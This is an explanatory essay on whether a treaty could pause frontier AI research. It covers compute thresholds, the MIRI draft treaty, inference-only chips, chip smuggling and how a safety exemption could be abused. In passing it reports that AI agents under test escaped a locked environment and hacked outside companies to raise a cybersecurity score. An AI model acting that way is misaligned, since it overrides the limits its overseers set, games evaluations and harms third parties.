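# Could a treaty pause frontier AI research, and could capabilities work continue under the name of safety?

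## What a pause would stop, and why safety research complicates it

A pause on frontier AI research is an agreed halt to making the most capable general-purpose AI systems more capable, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. "Frontier" means the best systems at a given moment, so a frontier model of 2024 is well behind in 2026. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, politicians have called for such a halt, mostly because they fear that developers will build something nobody can control. Some want states to agree to it by treaty, since a company or country that stops alone may let a rival take the lead.

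Most of the proposals would let AI safety research continue during a pause, and for many supporters that research is the reason to pause. But some safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general, so a treaty could ban a piece of work as capabilities research while allowing it as safety research.

### What goes into a more capable model

Developers make models more capable with three inputs: computing power (the chips and the time they run), data (the text, images and worked problems a model learns from) and algorithms (the methods that turn computing power and data into a working system).

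A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In the longest stage of training, the computer has the model guess what comes next in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters so that the next guess will be a little better. It does this trillions of times. Each arithmetic operation is called a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

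Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its training figures, which most of its competitors no longer do. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, floating-point operations (FLOP).

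Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes far less computation, about two operations per parameter per token. An answer of a thousand tokens takes some 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so Meta could have produced nearly fifty billion such answers with the computation used for the training run. People who want a pause therefore look first at training, which is large and concentrated and needs a building full of chips. But a halt to training alone would let owners keep running every finished model in as many copies as they have chips for, and some of those copies may be doing AI research.

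If a treaty only capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, researchers would still find better methods. As a made-up example, if those methods halved the FLOP needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the cap would achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty was signed, about twice Llama's total. Developers could also collect better data, or use existing models to write it. If a treaty instead banned new methods but didn't limit chips, companies could use more computing power with existing methods. Data is probably the hardest of the three to police, because anyone can copy it.

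Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, concedes much of this while arguing for an international ban. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he argues that a ban could be enforced through hardware, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for making them, and data centres are visible by satellite. But he expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed, possibly within a few years, to a level nobody can monitor. By his account, a limit on computing power would therefore work only temporarily unless something also slowed the research. For this reason, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restricts some research as well as large training runs.

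### Two kinds of research that overlap

If a treaty restricts research, someone has to decide which research it covers. Capabilities research enables general-purpose AI to do more, or makes it cheaper to build and run at the same level of ability. One example is FlashAttention, a technique that Stanford researchers published in 2022. It rearranges one of the central calculations in a language model so that the chip spends less time waiting for its memory. The model gives the same answers, but its developer pays less for them and can spend the savings on a bigger model.

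Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. One part of it, alignment research, tries to make them pursue the goals their developers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated that summer how the agents had behaved and why. Its investigation is a fairly pure case of safety research, because such work doesn't directly make any model better at anything.

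Reinforcement learning from human feedback is both safety research and capabilities research. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers worked on the method because nobody can write down "do what people want" as a formula. Companies then used it to turn programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions, such as ChatGPT. An official applying the two definitions could classify the method as either.

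Many people who want to delay frontier AI want the extra time for safety research, which a pause on all research would also stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because that year's models were too weak to show the failures that alignment researchers needed to study. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Miotti disagrees because he sees no technical solution in sight that would keep people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. Much of the argument about exemptions comes from this disagreement, since a treaty that restricts safety research would lose little if Miotti is right, but nearly all the benefit of the delay if Amodei is.

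### Three ways for a safety exemption to fail

A safety exemption would let safety research continue under a ban on capabilities research. It can fail through relabelling, or knowingly presenting capabilities research as safety research. For example, a company that wants its models to write better software could register a project on "oversight of AI-written code" and train a model to find and repair bugs. The description would be accurate but incomplete, and an honest safety team might propose the same experiments. Inspectors could still catch the company through its internal messages or a whistleblower, and the threat of prison might deter its managers.

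Capability spillover happens when honest safety research also makes a model more capable. Suppose a team worries about agents that go beyond their instructions, as the ones at OpenAI did, and trains a model to keep to its task more exactly. If the training works, the model also gets better at long jobs of every kind, because it drifts off task less often. The team has committed no offence to punish, so a treaty could prevent the gain only by restricting honest research or controlling what happens to its results. Spillover also makes relabelling hard to detect, because a capability gain from a safety project looks much the same from outside whether or not somebody planned it.

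The definition can also loosen under pressure, allowing more work without anyone breaking the treaty. The treaty might at first allow only tests on existing models. Safety researchers might then object, with some justice, that they can learn little about strong models from weak ones, and the parties might allow a little fine-tuning (further, shorter training of a finished model). Later they might allow one larger model, for study only. Amodei's point about 2023 shows how such a request could sound reasonable. He thinks current models are informative enough, but if the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from, a researcher five years into a pause can say the same of the models of 2026, and companies that want to build will readily support her.

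### A slower pace, a pause and a ban

The past year's public calls to slow, pause or ban frontier AI development differ on how much should stop and for how long, but newspapers have tended to treat them as the same. Under a slowdown, developers keep training stronger models but take longer over each step. Under a pause, they stop until a set date or until a condition is met. A ban forbids a kind of system, either indefinitely or until a deliberately distant end point.

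The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is milder than any of these. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it when it appeared on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, which AI systems largely carry out themselves. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which the Axios headline calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone went slower.

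Nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, a little over 3 per cent of OpenAI's and about 2 per cent of Google's AI staff signed the lab employees' open letter, according to a rough count that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories he quotes want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI can imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy opposes stopping and promises to fight any pause that lasts forever. Nate Soares of MIRI, who doesn't work at a lab, found the letter too soft about the danger. The wording probably had to be soft for people with such different views to sign it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a pause.

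Amodei's essay of September 2026 goes further and asks for a slower pace now. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build it first and because the world would forgo its benefits. He does want legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In June his company had sounded slightly more open to a halt. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes a co-founder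 who wanted a slowdown, or even a temporary pause, to be available as an option. The two positions are compatible, since one can want an option and hope never to use it. Still, Amodei runs a company that sells frontier models, and the slowdown he prefers would let it keep building them.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that in 2023 had asked for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, drafted the statement, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. The ban would not stop a company from training a better model next month, as long as the model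 fell short of superintelligence. But scientists would have to study safety to reach that consensus, so this ban, too, depends on safety research.

In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on 3 September for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Nine days later, according to Zee News (2026), he responded to Amodei by comparing pacing to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff, and said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping must negotiate a treaty containing both measures. He then introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would impose both measures in the United States and commit the government to working against superintelligence elsewhere, using means including international agreements and export controls. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It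 doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but Sanders was still pressing for its two main measures in the Senate after the November elections.

The bill is more specific than the open letters about what a pause would cover and how long it would last. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust every year. It would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that many operations, so the pause would also cover systems well behind the frontier. Adjusting the threshold every year is a sensible response to improving algorithms, provided the secretary knows how much they have improved, but companies keep many of their best methods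 secret. Lobbyists could also press for a higher threshold at each yearly adjustment.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this would also stop much alignment research, because alignment researchers work largely by fine-tuning models and seeing what changes. It would leave very little room for relabelling capabilities work as safety research, or for the work Amodei wants to spend the time on.

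The ban's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, counts as superintelligence any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) gives the test as exceeding human performance across most tasks. A lawyer could argue that existing systems already meet the first definition, while developers may have some way to go before they meet the second. This ambiguity exists before anyone has begun to enforce the ban, and "safety research" is unlikely to be any easier to define.

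Any such treaty could fail in two ways. The parties could break it, since each gains by doing so and fears that the others will break it first. Even if they all complied, the safety exemption could undo the pause by letting laboratories legally make AI systems more capable.

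## Two designs for halting the training of stronger models

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty under which states would forbid large training runs and monitor the chips that could perform them. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions made a more drastic proposal, under which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would sell chips that can only run them. Both proposals rely on the fact that very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and have to deal with the very large number of such chips already in use.

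### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and coalition officials would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using today's models.

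The upper threshold is strict. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computation as the threshold allows, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download, took about four and five times as much. The Sanders–Casar bill would start its pause at ten times this threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think guessing too high would do enormous harm.

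Safety researchers could still train some models under this limit. Llama 2, Meta's best model of 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. With approval, a safety team could still train a model of that size from scratch, and newer methods would make it better than Llama 2. But Amodei has a low opinion of the 2023 models as objects of study, so he would presumably find the allowance too small.

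No instrument outside a building can count the FLOP performed inside it, so the coalition would control the chips. To find them, police and intelligence services would compare sales records, mandatory reports from owners, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and carry out challenge inspections of suspected sites. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare many university laboratories and small companies. Officials would also track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

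Inspectors in those buildings would then have to tell training from inference. One clue is the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, whereas a chatbot's answer needs only the few chips that hold the model. At first, the inspectors would have continuous physical access to the machines. Scher and colleagues hope engineers will later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would allow fewer visits and a wider range of uses.

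If a state refused to cooperate, the coalition would begin with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If that failed, it would disrupt the state's AI project. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher discusses destroying a violator's infrastructure and acknowledges that it will be hard to distinguish benign from dangerous uses of AI. The threat is credible against a small country. But the United States and China would both sit on the council that governs the agreement, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Between them, the treaty would depend mostly on each being able to see that the other was complying.

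### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of sixteen chips looks safe at first. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen chips therefore perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly 190 years to complete a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but the draft allows runs of that size anyway.

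Better algorithms would make this calculation out of date. Suppose they cut the FLOP needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the states signed would take 27 times less, or 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen chips could finish it in 67 days. The owner would still be breaking the rules, since 3.7 × 10²² lies in the range that needs approval, but nobody would be monitoring a cluster of that size.

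Threefold is at the slow end of researchers' current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft. The table applies both ends of that range, and a round number between them, to a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of signing.

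| Yearly cut in the FLOP needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s | Years until the model needs only 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | 43 hours | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 12 minutes | 1.1 |

Sixtyfold gains seem unlikely to compound for three years, so the twelve minutes is not a forecast. But a single year of them would cut the compute needed to train the model to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which the sixteen chips could supply in a month. The last column is more worrying for the drafters because it involves no cheating. Once training the model takes less than 10²² FLOP, anyone may do it without asking permission.

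Owners could also get around the limit by working together. Twenty clusters of sixteen chips come to 320 H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months if their owners could link them over the internet. This distributed training is slower than training in one building because the chips spend more time waiting for each other's results, but the methods are improving. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their maximum size, and having internet providers or intelligence agencies look for the data transfers that distributed training produces. He concedes that a competent adversary might fool the internet providers, and that reducing the maximum size makes the monitoring more intrusive.

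Scher and colleagues allow the thresholds to be changed after the treaty takes effect. Lowering them helps up to a point, but each reduction brings more ordinary computers under supervision, and Barnett expects control through chips to become infeasible by the time somebody can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. The drafters therefore also try to slow algorithmic progress through the research restrictions in Articles VIII and IX.

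### The hardwired pause

Under the MIRI draft, the world would keep making chips that can train frontier models and would trust inspectors to prevent such training. Under the October 2026 proposal, the world would stop making those chips. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley and co-authors of the report, explain this "hardwired pause" in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. They also summarised it in a Mint op-ed with a third co-author, the economist Barry Eichengreen.

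Manufacturers would switch to inference-only chips. Holliday says these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and that designers could also make them run only models that had passed a safety standard. Owners would retire their old training-capable chips as factories produced more of the new ones. Users could still run chatbots and coding assistants at good speed during the pause.

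Today's chips handle both training and inference. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* attributes this to their combination of fast arithmetic, plentiful fast memory and links that let many chips pool that memory. But inference depends mainly on the memory, because the chip has to read the whole model for every token it generates. A designer can therefore leave out much of what training needs and still have a good inference chip.

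Such a chip might still be able to train a model. Running a model and training one both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. After each guess, training also requires working out how each parameter contributed to the error and then overwriting the parameters. A programmable chip that runs models well could probably do these extra steps badly, and someone with enough chips might accept that. Holliday claims only that the chips would not train new models efficiently.

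The most secure version is a chip with the parameters of one approved model built into its circuits. It can't train because it can't overwrite anything. Such chips exist, according to the op-ed, but they sell poorly because a better model soon replaces the one they contain. A pause would remove that problem and make them a better investment. But if researchers found a dangerous flaw in the model, the owner could filter its answers or scrap the chip, but could not retrain the model.

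Holliday speaks of a pause of maybe ten years, and the op-ed of "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, which nobody could do in secret. But suppose a determined government could hide 1,000 chips for that long. They would cost about $31 million at the H100 price in the MIRI draft and use less electricity than a big hospital. The pause would then last only until somebody could train a model like Astra on a hundredth of the hardware. That would take a little over four years if efficiency triples every year, or two years if it rises tenfold every year. For the pause to last ten years, efficiency could grow by no more than about 1.6-fold a year.

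A pause might slow progress that much. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so with fewer chips for experiments they would find fewer good methods. But existing models could still run on inference-only chips, where they could write code, assist with research, and generate training data for a small hidden cluster. In the op-ed, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday rely on hardware controls and do not propose a ban on research, though they accept that defection could become easier to hide as algorithms improve.

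They would also keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared and transparent work. The preserves would be this design's safety exemption, although the op-ed doesn't restrict them to safety research. Their size would matter a great deal, because a preserve with only 1,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, enough for a dozen runs at the level where the MIRI draft bans training altogether.

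Transparency would make relabelling risky, since inspectors and rival scientists could see every experiment and ask what it was for, but it would not prevent capability spillover. Suppose a team in the preserve honestly looks for a way to make models more truthful and finds one that also halves the cost of training. If the team publishes, as a transparent institution should, the owner of a hidden cluster can use the improvement without doing the research. If the governors keep the result secret, other safety researchers can't use it, and outside states have reason to wonder what else the governors are hiding.

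### Hidden chips

Both plans need a nearly complete count of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic about this because AI chips are expensive. A business that spends $10 million on computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to get the deduction, and there are further records when the maker sells the chips and when the owner writes them off. This is a good argument that honest owners' chips can be counted, but it doesn't cover owners who want to hide theirs.

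Recent cases suggest that smugglers can go undetected for years. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip smuggling, describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of a Californian server dealer, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false paperwork. In an earlier case, the alleged shipments ran from October 2022 to July 2025. Investigators pieced both cases together from shipping and payment records. Fithian's paper trail did exist, but they read it months or years later, when a buyer could already have finished several training runs.

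The same paper repeats an estimate that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025. That sum would buy 32,000 H100s at the price in the MIRI draft, and probably fewer at smugglers' prices. Running together, that many H100s would pass the draft's upper threshold in less than a day, but they would need more than a year to repeat Astra's training, even if they were as fast as OpenAI's chips. The smugglers' customers could therefore break the treaty easily but would have trouble overtaking the frontier. That gap is a good reason to set a low threshold, since most violations would then come well short of a catastrophe.

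Fithian similarly says that any discussion of verification should begin with the scale of cheating that would matter. According to the op-ed, moving the frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheat would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. This argument seems right for the first years of a pause and is his strongest reply, but it weakens with every improvement in algorithms, for the reasons in the table above.

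Monitoring the known chips more closely would not help with the unknown ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that such monitoring cannot prevent a secret data centre from developing better algorithms and training with them. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* asks whether every agreement has a breakdown point, a size at which training runs become too small to police. The paper it announces, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), doesn't find one for chip tracking. Stealing a few chips in transit is easier than stealing many, so enforcement gets gradually worse as the amounts shrink, rather than suddenly failing at some cluster size. This is inconvenient for negotiators, who will have no clear moment at which they have to act.

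The hardwired pause does have one advantage here, but only after some years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing while everyone complies, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner. So can a country that openly leaves the treaty. With 100,000 chips, it would need about five months to repeat Astra's training, while with a million it could in principle do it in a little over two weeks. The number of training-capable chips could keep rising under the MIRI draft, as long as inspectors tracked them, but would fall under the hardwired pause. A country that wanted to resume training would then eventually have to start making the chips again, which its rivals would notice.

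Until then, the hardwired pause would depend on the same inspectors as the MIRI draft. They would have to make sure that nobody trains anything on the old chips before their owners retire them, and Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. If the tools proved unreliable, Barnett's last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power. This would also shut down the AI services running on them, which would make the pause far more expensive.

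### China and the countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues don't think the United States could achieve much by pausing alone. They expect the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years.

They may be underrating the first of these delays. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and use American chips. If American companies stopped, there would be less to copy. This helps the case for an American slowdown, which is what ChinaTalk examines, but the delay would still be far short of ten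 years.

Holliday says that he and his colleagues studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. He suggests that an American pause might encourage China to take an interest. Fithian thinks that other states could considerably slow a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting its agreement. The hardwired pause could therefore help the two countries keep an agreement, but it offers no way to force either of them into one.

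Smaller countries are easier to deal with. They can't make frontier chips, so a coalition that controlled the supply could refuse to sell to them, or offer computing power for permitted uses as a reward for joining. Scher and colleagues expect most to join under American and Chinese influence. Barnett agrees that economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few holdouts. He worries more about countries that have already bought or smuggled in a large stock of chips, since export controls can't recover them.

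China is the only likely holdout with a serious chip industry. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that frontier chips depend on three suppliers of fast memory, in addition to the Dutch maker of printing machines and the Taiwanese chipmaker that Miotti counts on. *How to Catch a GPU* also judges that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today. Fithian says China has the second-best kind of printing machine but still needs foreign components and is not close to making everything itself.

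So the difficulty would be Chinese factories that everyone knows about. If China joined, the MIRI draft would have officials track the factories' output, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop production. The hardwired pause would also require inspectors to establish what each chip could do, since a factory might, for example, make chips capable of training and sell them as inference-only. If China stayed out, it could openly expand production with older machines, and the other countries could only try to cut off its supply of parts.

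This last remedy gets weaker the more often governments use it. According to Fithian, China is trying to build a complete supply chain because the United States and its allies have cut it off from parts of theirs. China also has some leverage, because it produces most refined rare earths, which the op-ed lists among the materials a pause could control. A joint agreement could use both countries' chokepoints. In a trade war, each side spends years learning to do without the other's supplies, which leaves fewer chokepoints for the next agreement.

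### What each year of delay changes

Barnett's paper is about governments that don't want a pause now but might want one later. He sorts the ways they could lose that option by how hard each would be to reverse. He considers some reversible, since a company's political influence may fade, a state that refuses inspections may later accept them, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that somebody has learned to fool. Chips that have spread across the world are hard to collect again, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to restrain it. He puts algorithmic progress in the worst group, as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make everyone who knows a method forget it.

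A late start would cause different problems for the two designs. The MIRI draft would mainly need lower thresholds. If efficiency triples every year, a treaty that begins three years late has to set its training limit 27 times lower to keep out the same models, and it has to lower its limit on unmonitored clusters as well. The hardwired pause would mostly have to deal with more chips, because every year of ordinary production adds to the stock that somebody must find, monitor and retire before the hardware can enforce the pause.

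Talk of a treaty could make chips harder to count. Barnett warns that states which expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Some may also keep large numbers in military data centres and refuse to let foreigners in. Even a government that was hiding no chips would then have trouble proving it, and its rivals would have to guess how many it had.

The largest risk he describes is that somebody trains a dangerous model before the pause begins, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to build a model that could. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few are enough to run it. Its parameters are a file that anyone with access can copy. For the best openly available models, the file is about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If the owner deleted it, other governments could not know that every copy was gone.

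Both designs let people keep using existing models, so both assume those models are safe enough to run. Barnett makes this assumption explicitly. If it is wrong, inspectors would also have to supervise inference, down to clusters of a few chips, and so police the ordinary use of AI that makes either pause tolerable. Inference-only chips would not help if the model they were permitted to run was dangerous.

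Barnett gives no date for the point of no return and doubts that governments could recognise it in time, so he advises them to act early, while tracking chips is still cheap. He wants the MIRI draft adopted, which may incline him to stress urgency, but his argument about algorithms rests only on the observation that they have been improving quickly. He concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

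## A draft ban on AI research and how it would be checked

Article VIII of the MIRI draft lists the research that states would restrict, and Article IX covers how they would check that it had stopped. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they don't think a halt could last without it. Steady gains in efficiency would erode any limit on chips, and researchers sometimes make sudden jumps as well. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold, a gain that would ordinarily take nearly two years. Officials might get no warning of another such jump. Somebody might even find a way to build AI with few chips, in which case counting chips would achieve very little.

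### Two versions of the ban

MIRI has published two versions of Article VIII, and one would stop much more work than the other. The earlier version, *Article VIII*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, training methods for consumer hardware or scattered computers, and better AI chips. The ban would cover FlashAttention, as well as a new model design that a hospital could run for half the cost.

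The version in the November 2025 paper is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. A new way of training general-purpose systems is restricted if it would "significantly" raise their capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation they need. The restrictions on chip research and distributed training remain, but other kinds of AI are now covered only if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The paper also permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

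The scope of the ban depends heavily on the article's adverbs. If ten improvements each made training 12 per cent more efficient, none of them would be dramatic, but together they would triple its efficiency, which is a year's progress at the slow end of the estimates. The paper's commentary on the article is stricter, because it would extend the prohibition to all research that might make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, which is close to the website version. An official who followed the commentary would forbid far more than one who followed the article, and an AI company's lawyers would certainly rely on the article's narrower wording.

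Companies could also label capabilities work as applied research, which the draft permits. The list of permitted applications includes "scientific discovery", and a good assistant for chemists has to read papers, plan experiments, write code and reason about the results. Officials would have to decide when such an assistant had become a general-purpose system rather than a chemistry tool.

### Who would draw the line

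A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and made it available to the division. Prohibited research would have to stop. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it, so a company could not get around the ban by dividing a project between countries.

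The division could redraw these categories when new information arrived or when a researcher asked it to. The Director-General, who runs the treaty's technical body, could also change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk. That change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. The veto would protect against the gradual loosening that critics of exemptions fear, because companies that wanted more freedom would have to persuade both governments. But either government could also use it to end an emergency restriction after thirty days, so a loophole that suited one of them might be hard to close.

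The drafters have not worked out what the categories should contain, which inspectors would need to know to enforce the ban. When a reader asked for a definition that could work in practice, Aaron Scher replied that they didn't have good answers about the details of Article VIII and that he would probably work on it next. His June 2026 paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, covers how to check compliance and leaves the choice of which research to restrict outside its scope. No post listed on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* up to September 2026 covers that choice.

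### What a safety team could do

Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. Under both, whether research is banned depends on what it would do, regardless of its purpose. One advantage is that a company gains nothing by calling its work safety research. Some safety work needs no exemption. METR could still investigate how existing agents behave, and researchers could still study what happens inside a finished model, because neither activity improves the methods for making models.

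The draft nevertheless relies on alignment research to end the halt. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a strong alignment field with years of success behind it, and they expect the world to work on alignment in the meantime. Yet only the article on training runs gives safety work special treatment. It lets the technical body make exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General deems safe, in some cases even above the training limit. Safety evaluations test models, whereas alignment researchers usually want to change them, so they would probably have to apply under the last category.

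Suppose a team wants to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B to admit when it doesn't know something. Each token of training takes about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP. The team could train on roughly four billion tokens, the length of some thirty thousand novels, before it needed permission. The ceiling for models that existed before the treaty is 10²³ FLOP, lower than for new ones, and the team would reach it at about 41 billion tokens. That's ample for most fine-tuning, so a team using familiar methods could do a good deal.

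A new method would be much harder to use, because Article VIII applies to research of any size. If officials expected the method to make models significantly more capable, they could prohibit even a small experiment. If they classed it as controlled, the team could test it under monitoring. For a run above 10²² FLOP, the technical body would first have to add the method to a whitelist. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then each have to approve the run. The team would have to persuade officials that its method was harmless before testing it at the scale where any harm was likely to appear. If it exceeded the limits without authorisation, it would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to build superintelligence, even if its intentions were good.

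Article IX of the draft addresses capability spillover. Each state would set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A team that found a cheaper way to train models could report it there instead of publishing or hiding it. But the team would have to recognise what it had found and give up some of the credit. The reports would also go to the Research Controls division, which would gradually collect the best forbidden methods in the world. Every member state would have a representative there, and some representatives would be tempted to copy the methods.

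### How many chips and people the research needs

Inspectors can find a frontier training run partly because it needs so many chips, but the research behind it often needs very few. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in pre-training (the long first stage of training) Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how much computation each innovation's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations on eight H100s, and the MIRI draft would leave up to 16 unmonitored. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two hours.

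Nine of the innovations took almost no computation, because they only rearranged a calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

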